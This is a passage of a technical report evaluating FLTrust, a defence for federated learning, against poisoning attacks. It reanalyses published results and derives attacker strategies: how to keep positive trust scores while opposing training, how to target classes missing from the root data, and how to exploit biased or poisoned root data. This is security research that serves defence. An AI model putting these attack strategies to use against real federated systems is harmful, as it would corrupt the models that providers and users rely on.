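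The experiments used 100 clients, except on HAR (30) and CH-MNIST (40), and 20% of the clients were malicious. In each round, every client trained for one step. The root dataset had 100 examples drawn at random from the same data as the clients' examples, so it differed from their data only by chance. The table gives the share of test examples that the final model misclassified.

| Dataset | Plain averaging, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, Trim attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack |
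|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| MNIST-0.5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| HAR | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The adaptive attack never raised FLTrust's error by more than 0.03. Other rules did far worse against the same malicious updates, even though the attacker had designed them for FLTrust. On CIFAR-10, the error reached 0.58 with Krum, 0.69 with trimmed mean, 0.82 with median and 0.90 with plain averaging. Random guessing among ten classes also gives an error of 0.90.

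The two MNIST rows are weaker evidence than the others. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 defence papers in *Decoding FL Defenses* and found that about 30% relied on MNIST alone. They argue that the dataset is so simple that models trained on it resist attacks even when the defence does little. The largest rises in the table are on Fashion-MNIST and CH-MNIST.

Training for one step per round, however, probably made the tests harder for FLTrust. Khan and colleagues found that attacks harm trimmed mean more in this kind of training, because the model learns more slowly and the attacker has more time. Benign updates also tend to agree least in this setting, which helps the attacker.

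#### Removing parts of the rule

Cao and colleagues also tested altered versions of FLTrust on MNIST-0.5, to find out which parts of the rule provide the protection.

| Version | No attack | Trim attack | Scaling attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Negative scores not clipped | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
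| Only long updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Root update averaged in with a score of 1 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

Clipping matters most. Without it, the error is 0.28 even when every client is honest, probably because of the near-zero denominators described earlier. Rescaling matters mainly against the Scaling attack. Stretching short updates makes little difference, since the version that only shortens long ones does at most 0.01 worse than FLTrust.

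The last row is hard to explain. Cao and colleagues attribute the worse results to the small root dataset, but a model trained on that dataset alone had an error of 0.21, far below 0.94. Averaging in the root update also moves the aggregate update closer to the root update's direction, which should make the model harder to attack.

#### How many malicious clients FLTrust tolerated

The paper gives two different figures for the share of malicious clients that FLTrust tolerates on MNIST-0.5 under the adaptive attack. One passage says up to 90%, the same as under the existing attacks, and the next paragraph says "over 40%". That paragraph also gives over 60% for MNIST-0.1, up to 60% for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, up to 40% for HAR and over 40% for CH-MNIST.

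The two passages don't strictly contradict each other, since 90% is over 40%, but people wouldn't normally describe a limit of 90% as "over 40%". Both require an error "similar" to that of plain averaging without attack, and neither gives a threshold for "similar".

The higher figure is plausible. With a perfect root update and 90 malicious clients out of 100, the lower bound derived earlier guarantees 48% of the forward movement that the benign clients would produce alone. But the paper's abstract gives a range of only 40% to 60%, which is safer to quote.

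### How strong was the adaptive attack?

Unless the attack was strong, these results do not show that FLTrust is robust. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, observe that most defences are tested against an "adaptive attacker", but that papers define the term so differently that their results are hard to compare. Khan and colleagues recommend attacks that are tailored to the defence and reduce its performance as much as possible. Algorithm 3 is tailored to FLTrust, but there are good reasons to doubt that it comes close to doing the most damage possible. The analysis below is original to this report and uses the algorithm and settings as published.

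#### An easier way to maximise h

The objective h looks complicated because each malicious update has as many entries as the model has parameters. But it depends on each update through only two numbers. One is the update's cosine similarity to the root update, cᵢ = ⟨e′ᵢ, e₀⟩. The other is its product with the sign vector, yᵢ = ⟨e′ᵢ, s⟩. If all the malicious cosines are positive, then

s·g′ / ‖g₀‖ = (c₁·y₁ + … + cₘ·yₘ + B) / (c₁ + … + cₘ + S)

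As before, S is the sum of the benign clients' trust scores. B is the sum of the benign clients' products with s, each weighted by that client's trust score. The attacker can't change S or B.

Any part of a malicious update that is perpendicular to both e₀ and s uses up some of the update's length without affecting h. The best update therefore lies in the plane containing e₀ and s, and a single angle describes it. If the cosine between e₀ and s is positive, as it should be when the root data are reasonably good, the malicious clients do best by all sending the same update. An attacker could then find the exact maximum by trying a few hundred angles, much as Fang and colleagues searched for λ when attacking Krum.

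The gradient isn't hard to compute either. Cao and colleagues considered it impractical because it involves a Jacobian, a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. But h contains only the product of this matrix with s, which simplifies. With W for the sum of all trust scores, the gradient with respect to one malicious update is

−(‖g₀‖ / W) · [cᵢ·s + (yᵢ − s·g′/‖g₀‖)·e₀]

This is a combination of s and e₀, two vectors the attacker already has, so random probing was unnecessary. It also made the search much less effective.

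#### What random probing costs

The network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST has about 140,000 parameters, assuming its convolution layers don't pad the image edges. At this size, the probe γu in step 3 has a length of about 1.3, which is longer than the vector it perturbs. A probe this long would normally be useless for estimating a gradient, because it evaluates the function too far from the point where the gradient is needed.

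The probe's length is harmless here because it is spread over 140,000 dimensions. The probe moves the update by only about 0.0035 along any one fixed direction, and h depends only on the update's components along e₀ and s. This holds if the attacker evaluates h exactly as the paper writes it. If the code first scaled the probed vector back to length 1, its dot products with e₀ and s would both shrink by about 40% at every probe, whatever the random direction, and this change would hide the useful signal.

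The main problem is that the gradient estimate is noisy. It always points along the random vector u or exactly against it, and almost all of u lies outside the plane that matters. Liu and colleagues show that the squared error of such an estimate grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and that shorter probes don't remove it. The usual remedy is to average the estimates from several random directions before each move, but Algorithm 3 uses only one direction.

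It is possible to work out roughly how far the search can get. Over 100 moves, the useful parts add up while the random parts partly cancel, as in a random walk. The ratio of useful to random movement is then about

√(100 / 140,000) ≈ 0.027

Because step 4 keeps the update at length 1, the search can turn it only about 1.5 degrees in the intended direction. A larger step size doesn't help, since it enlarges the random part equally. Each round starts again from the Trim attack, so progress doesn't carry over between rounds. On the HAR model, which is much smaller at about 3,400 parameters, the search could turn the update about 10 degrees.

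#### A poor starting point

The adaptive attack probably left many malicious updates unchanged. The Trim attack works against the clean aggregate update, so its updates tend to have a negative cosine with any reasonably accurate root update, and therefore a trust score of zero. A small change to such an update leaves the score at zero, so h doesn't change, the estimated gradient is exactly zero, and Algorithm 3 returns the original Trim update. The search can start only if the cosine is already positive or within a few thousandths of zero.

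The attacker could avoid this by starting from an honest update, because malicious updates that stay close to honest training can keep a positive trust score. When Perifanis and Pavlidis ran tests with clients trained on poisoned data, every client, honest or malicious, had a positive score in every round.

#### Does the evidence fit?

If the search hardly moved the malicious updates, the adaptive attack should damage FLTrust about as much as the Trim attack does. The main results match this expectation, with FLTrust's error identical to two decimal places under both attacks on all six datasets.

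The two attacks do affect other rules differently. With plain averaging on MNIST-0.5, for example, the error is 0.28 under the Trim attack and 0.13 under the adaptive attack. But the final rescaling in step 6 could explain this difference, since plain averaging is sensitive to the length of an update and FLTrust is not.

Two other results fit less well. When the server included the root update in the average, the error was 0.10 under the Trim attack and 0.94 under the adaptive attack, even though that version also rescales every update. The adaptive attack also sometimes did much more damage than the Trim attack when the root dataset was heavily biased towards one class. In those runs, the search must have changed the malicious updates in a way that raised the error.

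One possible explanation is that training was already close to collapse, and a slight difference between the attacks was enough to cause it. Errors of around 0.90 do suggest a collapse, because a model with that error has learned nothing useful. Another is that the authors' code did more than the published algorithm. The paper reports error rates but not the values of h that the search reached, which would help settle the question.

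#### Is h the right objective?

Even an exact maximum of h might do little harm when the root update is accurate. To see this, take 20 malicious clients out of 100 and a perfect root update, and assume again that the benign clients' sideways parts cancel. If the entries of the root update follow a normal distribution, its cosine with its own sign vector is about 0.8. The best malicious update in the plane then has these effects:

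| | Benign cosine 0.6 | Benign cosine 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best malicious cosine | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Movement along the sign vector | falls by 22% | falls by 84% |
| Movement along the root update | falls from 0.60 to 0.58 | rises from 0.20 to 0.24 |

In the second case the attack succeeds by its own measure, removing most of the movement along s. But the model moves slightly faster along the root update, which in this example is the direction that reduces the loss most steeply. The two results differ because s gives every parameter the same weight, while the effect on the loss depends mostly on the parameters with large gradients. The sign vector makes sense against trimmed mean and median, which handle each parameter separately. An objective based on signs may not suit FLTrust, which scores the direction of the whole update.

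To raise the error rate, an attacker would do better to target the loss itself or the places where the root update is wrong. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks on FLTrust may exist and leave designing one to future work. Faker, a later attack from *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (2023), replaces h with a different optimisation problem, which includes the constraint that FLTrust must not discard the malicious update.

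## What does an attacker gain when the root data are few or unrepresentative?

FLTrust's aggregate update never points against the root update, but it can point against the clean update, which is the update that the full, clean training data would give. The root and clean updates point in the same direction only when the root data are perfect. Real root data are limited in number and may contain too much of one class or none of another. They may also come from a different source than the clients' data or include examples that an attacker planted. Each of these defects creates an angle between the root and clean updates, called the root angle, which an attacker can use to move the model against the clean update while still receiving positive trust scores.

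### A positive score for a harmful update

The derivation in this part is original to this report. The root angle is θ, and the length of the root update is the unit of length. The attacker sends an update at an angle φ from the root update, in the plane containing the root and clean updates, on the opposite side of the root update from the clean update. The malicious update's trust score is cos φ, and its movement along the clean update is cos(φ + θ).

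Let θ be the angle between the root update and the clean update, and let φ be the angle between the root update and an attacker's update that tilts away from the clean one. The attacker's update earns a positive trust score when φ is below 90°, and it opposes the clean update when φ exceeds 90° − θ. Any angle between these limits does both, so if θ is 30°, the attacker can use any φ between 60° and 90°. With a perfect root update, θ is 0° and no such angle exists.

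FLTrust weights each update by its score, so the damage depends on the product of the two quantities:

cos φ · cos(φ + θ) = ½ · [cos θ + cos(2φ + θ)]

This is lowest at φ = 90° − θ/2, in the middle of the range. There the malicious update has a trust score of sin(θ/2) and moves the model by the same amount against the clean update, so

greatest trust-weighted opposition = (1 − cos θ)/2

Leaving the plane doesn't help the attacker, because it uses up length without adding any opposition.

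Suppose 80 benign clients each have a cosine of 0.6 with the clean update, and 20 malicious clients all send the update just described. The benign clients' cosine with the root update also matters, and the example sets it at 0.6·cos θ. This is an independence assumption. It means that the ways in which a benign update departs from the clean one have nothing to do with the ways in which the root update departs from it. Progress along the clean update in one round is then

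progress = [80 · 0.6·cos θ · 0.6 − 20 · (1 − cos θ)/2] / [80 · 0.6·cos θ + 20 · sin(θ/2)]

Without the malicious clients, progress is 0.60 at any root angle below 90°, because cos θ lowers every benign score by the same factor and then cancels. The weakness of a poor root dataset can therefore go unnoticed until someone attacks.

With the malicious clients included, progress is (25.92 − 1) / (43.2 + 4.5), or about 0.52, when the cosine between the root update and the clean one is 0.9. At a cosine of 0.3, progress falls to (8.64 − 7) / (14.4 + 11.8), or about 0.06, and training almost stops. If 25 of the 100 clients are malicious at this lower cosine, progress is −0.02 and the model moves backwards.

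The last two columns of the table give the smallest number of malicious clients, out of 100, that reverses progress.

| cos θ | Root angle | Malicious trust score | Progress with 20 malicious clients | Needed to reverse, benign cosine 0.6 | Needed to reverse, benign cosine 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.22 | 0.52 | 87 | 42 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.39 | 0.42 | 63 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.50 | 0.28 | 42 | 8 |
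| 0.3 | 73° | 0.59 | 0.06 | 24 | 4 |

The progress figures slightly understate what an attacker can do when the root data are good. At a cosine of 0.9, an update 64° from the root update lowers progress to 0.50. This update is almost perpendicular to the clean update and barely opposes it, but it takes more trust away from the benign clients. The numbers needed for a reversal are exact because the trust in the denominator can't change the sign of the result.

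The server would have trouble noticing a reversal. In the case with 25 malicious clients, the aggregate update moves 0.40 in the direction of the root update, compared with 0.18 without an attack. So if the steps are small, the loss on the root data falls more than twice as fast as it does without an attack, while the loss on the clients' data rises.

### Too few root examples

A root dataset drawn at random from the right distribution is correct on average, and its update misses the clean one only by chance. How far it misses depends on how much the gradients of single examples vary. Let r be the typical distance of one example's gradient from the average gradient, divided by the length of the average gradient. Averaging over B examples divides the error by √B, which gives

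cos θ ≈ 1 / √(1 + r²/B)

If r is 10, a value chosen only for illustration, a batch of 32 examples gives a cosine of about 0.49 and a batch of 500 gives 0.91.

The size of the batch that the server draws in each round, 32 examples in most of the FLTrust tests, matters more here than the size of the root dataset. A larger root dataset doesn't narrow the typical root angle in a single round, because a random 32 out of 500 examples are as noisy as a random 32 out of 50. It does reduce the share of the squared error that stays the same from round to round. That share is the batch size divided by the size of the root dataset, or 64% with 50 root examples, 32% with 100 and 6% with 500. The rest of the error is new in every round and tends to average out, unless the attacker sees each root update and adjusts to it.

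Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on MNIST-0.5, with 20% of the clients malicious. They found 100 examples sufficient. At that size, FLTrust's error under attack was similar to that of plain averaging without attack, and the Scaling attack almost never succeeded. Larger root datasets only slightly lowered the error and the Scaling attack's success rate.

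If the batch stayed at 32 throughout, the calculation above suggests why the gains were so small, and the experiment doesn't show what a server would gain by using all 500 examples in every round. The experiment also covers only one dataset, and an easy one. Perifanis and Pavlidis's server went through all 1,000 root images once per round, in batches of 128, so each root update drew on the whole root dataset.

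Sampling noise gets worse as training succeeds, because the clean update shrinks near the optimum and r rises. If r goes from 10 to 20, the cosine for a batch of 32 falls from 0.49 to 0.27. If benign clients also take one step on 32 examples, their updates become less accurate by the same amount. Under the formula above, the number of malicious clients needed for a reversal then drops from about 32 to 6 in every 100.

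Such a reversal limits itself, however, because pushing the model away from the optimum makes the clean update longer again, which narrows the root angle until training resumes. An attacker can use noise to hold the model somewhat short of the optimum, but can't make it collapse this way. The FLTrust paper reports that error rises by 0.03 or less with representative root data. This would fit the explanation above, but it would equally fit an adaptive attack that was too weak to exploit the noise.

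### Too much of one class

Adding examples doesn't correct a root dataset if its mix of classes stays wrong. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of a skewed mix by drawing a chosen fraction of the 100 root examples, called the bias probability, from class 1 and the rest evenly from the other classes.

In a rough model, again derived here, the root angle grows quickly with bias. Suppose each of ten classes contributes an equally strong update in its own direction, perpendicular to the others. The clean update weights these directions equally, while the root update weights them by each class's share of the root data. Bias probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 then give cosines of 0.95, 0.71, 0.51 and 0.39, before any sampling noise. The noise is also considerable at 0.8, because only 20 root examples remain for the other nine classes. A batch of 32 contains about six of them, so at least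 three classes are missing from a typical round.

Each cell of the next table gives two error rates for FLTrust from the paper, first without attack and then under the adaptive attack by 20% of the clients. In the column for representative data, the bias probability is 0.1 for the first four datasets, 0.17 for HAR and 0.125 for CH-MNIST.

| Dataset | Representative | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
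| MNIST-0.1 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.34 / 0.90 |
| MNIST-0.5 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| HAR | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
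| CH-MNIST | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that FLTrust works well as long as the root data do not diverge too much from the training data. This clearly holds at a bias probability of 0.2, where the error under the adaptive attack is at most 0.01 higher than with representative data. It also holds on most datasets at 0.4, but on CIFAR-10 the attack raises the error from 0.18 to 0.27.

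The difference between the two numbers in a cell is the error added by the attack. On CIFAR-10 at 0.8 the attack adds none, because the model fails just as badly without it. On MNIST-0.5 at 0.8, FLTrust has an error of 0.11 without an attack, which a provider might accept, and 0.90 under attack. Fashion-MNIST and CH-MNIST show the same pattern at 0.6 and 0.8. A provider that tested such a system only with honest clients would see a small loss of accuracy and miss the much larger loss that an attack can cause.

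#### Why the failures are sudden

Error on Fashion-MNIST jumps from 0.16 to 0.90 between two neighbouring columns. Class bias can produce such a tipping point because it lacks the mechanism that limits sampling noise. Once the attack pushes the model backwards, performance drops most on the classes that are rare in the root data. Their share of the clean update grows, but the root update gives them little weight, so the root angle widens further and the model becomes easier to damage in the next round.

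A root dataset that contains only one class can ruin training even without an attacker. Training on it pushes the model to predict that class for every input. Once the model does, its loss on the root data is close to zero and the root update becomes very short. FLTrust rescales every client's update to that length, so the benign clients can barely correct the model.

The error rates on MNIST are consistent with this explanation. The digit 1 makes up 11.35% of the MNIST test images, so a model that labels every image a 1 has an error rate of 0.89. The error rate is also 0.89 for MNIST-0.5 at a bias probability of 1.0 under the label-flipping, Krum and Trim attacks. This doesn't prove that those models labeled every image a 1, since the paper gives no error rates by class.

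#### Uneven clients make it worse

The independence assumption fails when clients hold different mixes of classes. If the root dataset consists mostly of class 1 examples, the server's update is most similar to updates from clients with many such examples. FLTrust gives those clients more weight, which carries the root data's bias into the aggregate update even without an attack.

With no attack and a bias probability of 1.0, the error is 0.34 on MNIST-0.1, where all clients have the same mix of digits, and 0.80 on MNIST-0.5, where the mix differs between clients. At a bias probability of 0.8, the errors are 0.05 and 0.11. These results support a claim in *FedGuard* (2025), which proposes another defence, that methods based on trusted server data become much less effective when clients' data differ strongly.

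The FLTrust tests used clients whose data differed only to a limited extent. In MNIST-0.5, a client from the group for the digit 5 has about 300 images of 5s and about 33 of every other digit. Khan and colleagues compared this way of dividing data with another common method, random draws from a Dirichlet distribution. FLTrust's method gave every client all the classes and nearly the same number of examples, while both varied widely under the Dirichlet draws. With data divided that way, some benign clients might have no examples of the class that dominates the root data, and they would probably score close to zero.

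#### The adaptive attack was not the worst one

On MNIST-0.1 at a bias probability of 0.6, the adaptive attack raised the error only to 0.12, while the Krum attack, designed against a different aggregation rule, raised it to 0.89. An attacker with full knowledge of FLTrust could have copied the Krum attack, so the adaptive attack's error rates can't be taken as the worst case.

The Krum attack's malicious updates reverse the sign of every parameter's normal change, so they would score zero against an accurate root update. They can do damage only with a positive score, so the attack's success implies that the biased root update leaned towards the reversed signs in at least some rounds. Once the root angle passes 90°, an exact reversal of the clean update scores positively, so an attacker doesn't have to compromise between trust and harm.

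The Scaling attack gained almost nothing from the bias. Up to a bias probability of 0.8, its backdoor worked on at most 6% of the test examples carrying the trigger on every dataset. The success rate was large only on HAR at a bias probability of 1.0, where it reached 34%. If the paper numbers its classes from 0, as it does for label flipping, class 1 on HAR is "walking upstairs", which is also the backdoor's target label. A model that predicts this class more often for other reasons would raise the success rate even if the backdoor had no effect.

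#### A later test with 100 classes

Mouri and colleagues repeated the bias experiment in 2026 on Purchase-100, a dataset of customers' buying patterns with 100 classes. A fifth of the clients used XFED, an attack the team designed, in which each malicious client shifts its own honest update in the opposite direction. The clients don't need to know the server's aggregation rule.

| Bias probability | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy lost to the attack (points) |
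|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.9 | 8.8 |
| 0.3 | 71.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 68.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.7 | 61.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.9 | 60.2 | 17.1 |

Biased root data again reduce both accuracy and security, but the decline is gradual and FLTrust never collapses. An attack adapted to FLTrust might well have done more damage. Even an unadapted attack gains from bias, partly because some benign updates point against a badly biased root update, and reversing such an update gives it a positive trust score.

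Differences of one or two points between bias levels in the table may be chance, but the doubling from the first row to the last probably isn't. On MNIST, Mouri and colleagues changed only how many past global models the attack remembered, and FLTrust's accuracy loss varied between 1.8 and 7.5 points with no clear trend. The bias results in the FLTrust paper need the same caution because they give one figure per setting with no measure of spread. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a comparison of backdoor defences for detecting network intrusions, found variation of 0.10 to 0.31 between runs with different random seeds in its hardest settings. Going from three seeds to six changed one attack's success rate from 0.36 to 0.48.

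### Classes the root data lack

The Purchase-100 results also come from root datasets with missing classes. Mouri and colleagues used 100 root examples and describe a bias probability of 0.1 as giving every class an equal share. An equal split is correct for ten classes, but with 100 classes, this setting gives ten examples to one class and leaves 90 for the other 99, so at least nine classes have none. At 0.9, only ten examples remain for the other 99 classes, so the root dataset covers at most 11 classes.

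Even so, the model reached 60% accuracy without attack. If the test data are even roughly balanced, it could not have done this by recognising only 11 classes, so it must have learned the others from the clients' updates. This is possible because the root update doesn't enter the average. A benign client's update can be trusted because part of it agrees with the root data, and the rest of the update then adds what the client has learned about other classes.

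Malicious clients can use the same route. Another calculation made for this report uses the model of ten perpendicular, equally strong class directions, with one class missing from the root data. The cosine between the root update and the clean update is still 0.95, so the root data look good by the earlier measure. The attacker targets the missing class and ignores overall progress. Each malicious client sends an update that combines equal parts of honest training on the nine known classes and the reverse of training on the tenth. This update is at 45° to the root update, so its trust score is 0.71.

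Take 20 such clients and 80 benign ones whose cosine with the clean update is 0.6, all with the same mix of classes.

| Movement per round | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Along the root update (nine known classes) | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Along the direction of the missing class | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Along the clean update (all ten classes) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The model learns the nine classes in the root data slightly faster than before and starts to unlearn the tenth. Overall progress hardly changes, and the loss on the root data does not reveal the attack because those data contain no examples of the attacked class.

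Under these assumptions, 18 malicious clients out of 100 are enough at the start. As the model gets worse at the missing class, that class takes up more of the benign clients' updates, which counteracts the attack, and 18 attackers may no longer suffice. The most that n benign clients with cosine b can contribute in this direction, weighted by trust, is n·b²/2, while m malicious clients contribute m/2. The attack therefore succeeds despite this response once m exceeds n·b². That requires 27 malicious clients in 100 if b is 0.6, but only 4 if b is 0.2.

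Real classes share most of a network's parameters, so their update directions are not perpendicular. This probably helps the attacker in the output layer, where the root update itself makes the model less likely to predict a class missing from the root data.

A literature search found no attack aimed at classes that the root data lack. Root data with missing classes have so far been tested only against attacks with other aims. At a bias probability of 1.0, the root data in the FLTrust paper contain only one class, but the paper's untargeted attacks are meant to raise the overall error, which on most of the datasets was already very high without an attack. An attack on a missing class would be hard to detect in tests that report only overall error, because losing one class out of ten adds at most about 0.10 to the error and losing one out of 100 adds about 0.01.

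Some classes are also very hard for a provider to cover. In one of the network-traffic datasets in *When Does Trust Help?*, the computer-worm class had five examples, and none of the methods learned it. A small root dataset with the same proportions would almost certainly contain no worms. An attacker may want an intrusion detection system to miss just such a rare class.

*CELEST* (2022), a federated threat-detection system, uses several trusted datasets held by different clients, because an attack that goes undetected on one may be detected on another. Its rule compares the model's performance with and without each client, so it isn't direct evidence about cosine scores, but the argument for wider coverage also applies to FLTrust.

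### Root data from a different source

A root dataset can contain every class in the right proportions and still differ from the clients' data, which machine-learning researchers call domain shift. Employees who type on a company's keyboard probably use different words and make different mistakes than the public does. Hired workers may write digits more neatly than the people whose handwriting the model will process.

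Unrepresentative root data add an error to the server's update that doesn't shrink as the provider collects more examples from the same source. If this error is perpendicular to the clean update and equally long, the cosine between the server's update and the clean one can't rise above 0.71. The theorem in the FLTrust paper excludes unrepresentative root data by assumption.

Domain shift may be harder to notice than class bias. A provider can count the classes in its root dataset, but it can't inspect the clients' data to see how their inputs differ. If all benign clients differ from the root data in the same way, their trust scores fall together. Their relative weights stay the same, as in the example at the start of this section, so training without attackers looks normal. Malicious clients still gain influence, because they can match the root update more closely than benign clients do.

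An attacker can also target inputs that only the clients have, as with a missing class. For a keyboard model, these might be slang words that no employee typed. The attacker could reverse the change that honest training on those words would produce and add it to an otherwise honest update. This would barely change the model's predictions on the root data, so it would lower the attacker's trust score only slightly.

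Cao and colleagues took their root examples from the same collections as the clients' data in every test, including those with class bias. Their results therefore don't cover domain shift between the root data and the clients' data, whether an attacker causes it or it arises without one. The literature search found no later test of FLTrust that deliberately varies this shift.

### Poisoned root data

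An attacker who can place examples in the root dataset can choose the root angle, which the defects described so far leave to chance or carelessness. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may not withstand this attack, which they say could happen if the provider collects root data from the internet or an insider tampers with them.

A few mislabeled examples can be enough to skew the root update, because it averages gradients and wrong labels produce large ones. In a standard classifier, the gradient in the output layer is proportional to the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the label. If the model classifies an image correctly with 99% confidence, this difference has a length of about 0.014. If the same image has a wrong label, the length is about 1.4, or about 100 times as long.

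Once the model is well trained, one mislabeled example among 100 root examples can have as much influence as the other 99 combined. With batches of 32, the mislabeled example enters the root update in about a third of the rounds, where it can outweigh the 31 correct examples by three to one. Early in training, when the model is unsure about every example, it has little more influence than any other. These figures come from a calculation for this report, which assumes that all the images have equally strong features.

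The harm then comes through the trust scores. Malicious clients can train on the same wrong labels, so that their updates agree with the root update in rounds when the poisoned example dominates it. Benign clients train on the correct label, so their scores fall in those rounds. The poisoned example's large gradient also lengthens the root update. Because client updates are rescaled to that length, the model takes a larger step when the scores are least reliable. An accidental labelling error could distort the scores in the same way, but malicious clients would have to know about it to exploit it fully.

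Cao and colleagues argue that the root dataset is small enough for a provider's own employees to create and label a clean one at little cost. This protects against poisoned data from the internet, but less against insiders, because the employees who label the data are insiders themselves and each example has more influence in a smaller dataset. Cao and colleagues don't test a poisoned root dataset, and the literature search found no later study that does so for FLTrust.

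## Can an attack succeed without seeing the root update?

Cao and colleagues gave their adaptive attacker the root update, which an attacker outside the server would have to guess. A rough guess can be enough because FLTrust scores only an update's direction. A malicious client needs a vector that points roughly the same way as the root update, which it can then turn towards the direction it wants to push the model.

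### Stand-ins for the root update

A malicious client that can't see the root update can most simply use its own honest update instead, which it gets by training as instructed, with no extra work. This substitute is imperfect because the client's data differ from everyone else's. Under the noise model used earlier, where each honest update is a common part plus independent noise, the substitute has the same cosine with the root update as any benign client's update. The malicious client therefore starts with an ordinary benign trust score and loses part of it by turning its submitted update away from the honest one.

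Malicious clients that work together can average their honest updates, which cancels much of the noise. If a single honest update has a cosine of b with a perfect root update, the average of m of them has a cosine of

1 / √(1 + (1/b² − 1)/m)

With b = 0.2 and 20 colluding clients, the average has a cosine of 0.67, more than three times a benign client's score.

Even a client with no data can use the latest change in the global model, which it computes by subtracting the previous global model from the current one. This change is the previous round's aggregate update times the learning rate, so it already averages over all the clients that took part.

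The next table compares these stand-ins in a setting with 20 malicious and 80 benign clients. The figures are calculated from the earlier formula for the best sideways push, not taken from a published paper. They assume a perfect root update whose direction doesn't change between rounds.

| Stand-in | Its cosine, benign cosine 0.6 | Sideways push | Its cosine, benign cosine 0.2 | Sideways push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
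| The client's own honest update | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Average of 20 colluders' honest updates | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Last change of the global model | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| The root update itself | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

A client that relies on its own update gains nothing when benign scores are low, because its own score falls with theirs. Its push stays at 0.11, about half of what equal weighting would allow. An attacker that uses either kind of average recovers most of the push it would have with full knowledge. Ozfatura, Ozfatura and colleagues (2022) note in *Byzantines Can Also Learn From History* that greater variance among clients' updates makes attacks easier to hide. Under FLTrust, this mainly helps attackers who can average out the variance.

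If the noise in a real root update is independent of the clients' data, it lowers every client's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change this comparison much.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that the colluders share. If all the devices an attacker has taken over belong to people in one country, their average update still reflects that country's language or handwriting. A lone client can average its own updates over several rounds, but this removes only the noise from its choice of training examples in each round and leaves the effect of whatever is unusual about its data.

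The last global change has a different weakness: it is one round old. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, a gradient step with learning rate α multiplies the gradient by 1 − αλ. The old direction is still good where αλ is small, but where αλ exceeds 1, the step overshoots and the next honest update points the opposite way. The last change also includes the malicious clients' contribution from the previous round, so an attacker should subtract that contribution before using the change.

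All three stand-ins estimate the clean update, which reflects what the clients' data have in common. They reveal little about how the root data differ from the clients' data. An attacker who wants to exploit a large root angle still has to guess what is wrong with the root dataset, for example that a company's own employees typed it.

### Faker: scaling the client's own parameters

In *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, Zhilin Wang, Qin Hu and Xukai Zou proposed Faker, an untargeted attack that uses the client's own honest training as a stand-in for the root update. Faker works with whole models, meaning all the parameters after local training, rather than with updates.

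The malicious client trains an honest local model w and multiplies each parameter wⱼ by a positive number aⱼ. It wants the result to look similar to w while having very different parameter values. Wang and colleagues measure the difference by the sum of the multipliers and maximise the product of similarity and difference. For FLTrust, they define similarity as the cosine between the two models times the ratio of their lengths, and they print the objective as

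f = (Σ wⱼ²aⱼ) · (Σ aⱼ) / (Σ wⱼ²aⱼ²)

The printed formula doesn't match the definition. The defined ratio divides the malicious model's length by the honest model's length, and multiplying this by the cosine gives Σwⱼ²aⱼ / Σwⱼ². The inverse ratio gives the printed formula. The error is probably in the definition, because an attacker using it could increase the objective without limit by enlarging all the multipliers aⱼ. The printed objective has a maximum, and multiplying every aⱼ by the same number doesn't change it.

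Solving for all the multipliers at once would take a lot of computation, so the attack gives all but one of them random positive values and solves for the last. The paper's Theorem 2 states the solution, and differentiating the printed objective confirms it. FLTrust's requirement of a positive cosine adds no difficulty, because multiplying by positive numbers doesn't change any signs, so the malicious model always has a positive cosine with the honest one.

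To save time, parameters in the same layer can share a multiplier. The main experiments used two multipliers, one for a single layer, such as the output layer, and one for all other parameters. With this grouping, an attack on FLTrust took 0.015 seconds on MNIST, compared with 0.53 seconds when each parameter had its own multiplier. Using separate multipliers barely increased the damage. FLTrust's error stayed at 0.90 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and rose from 0.60 to 0.63 on Fashion-MNIST.

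#### What the objective rewards

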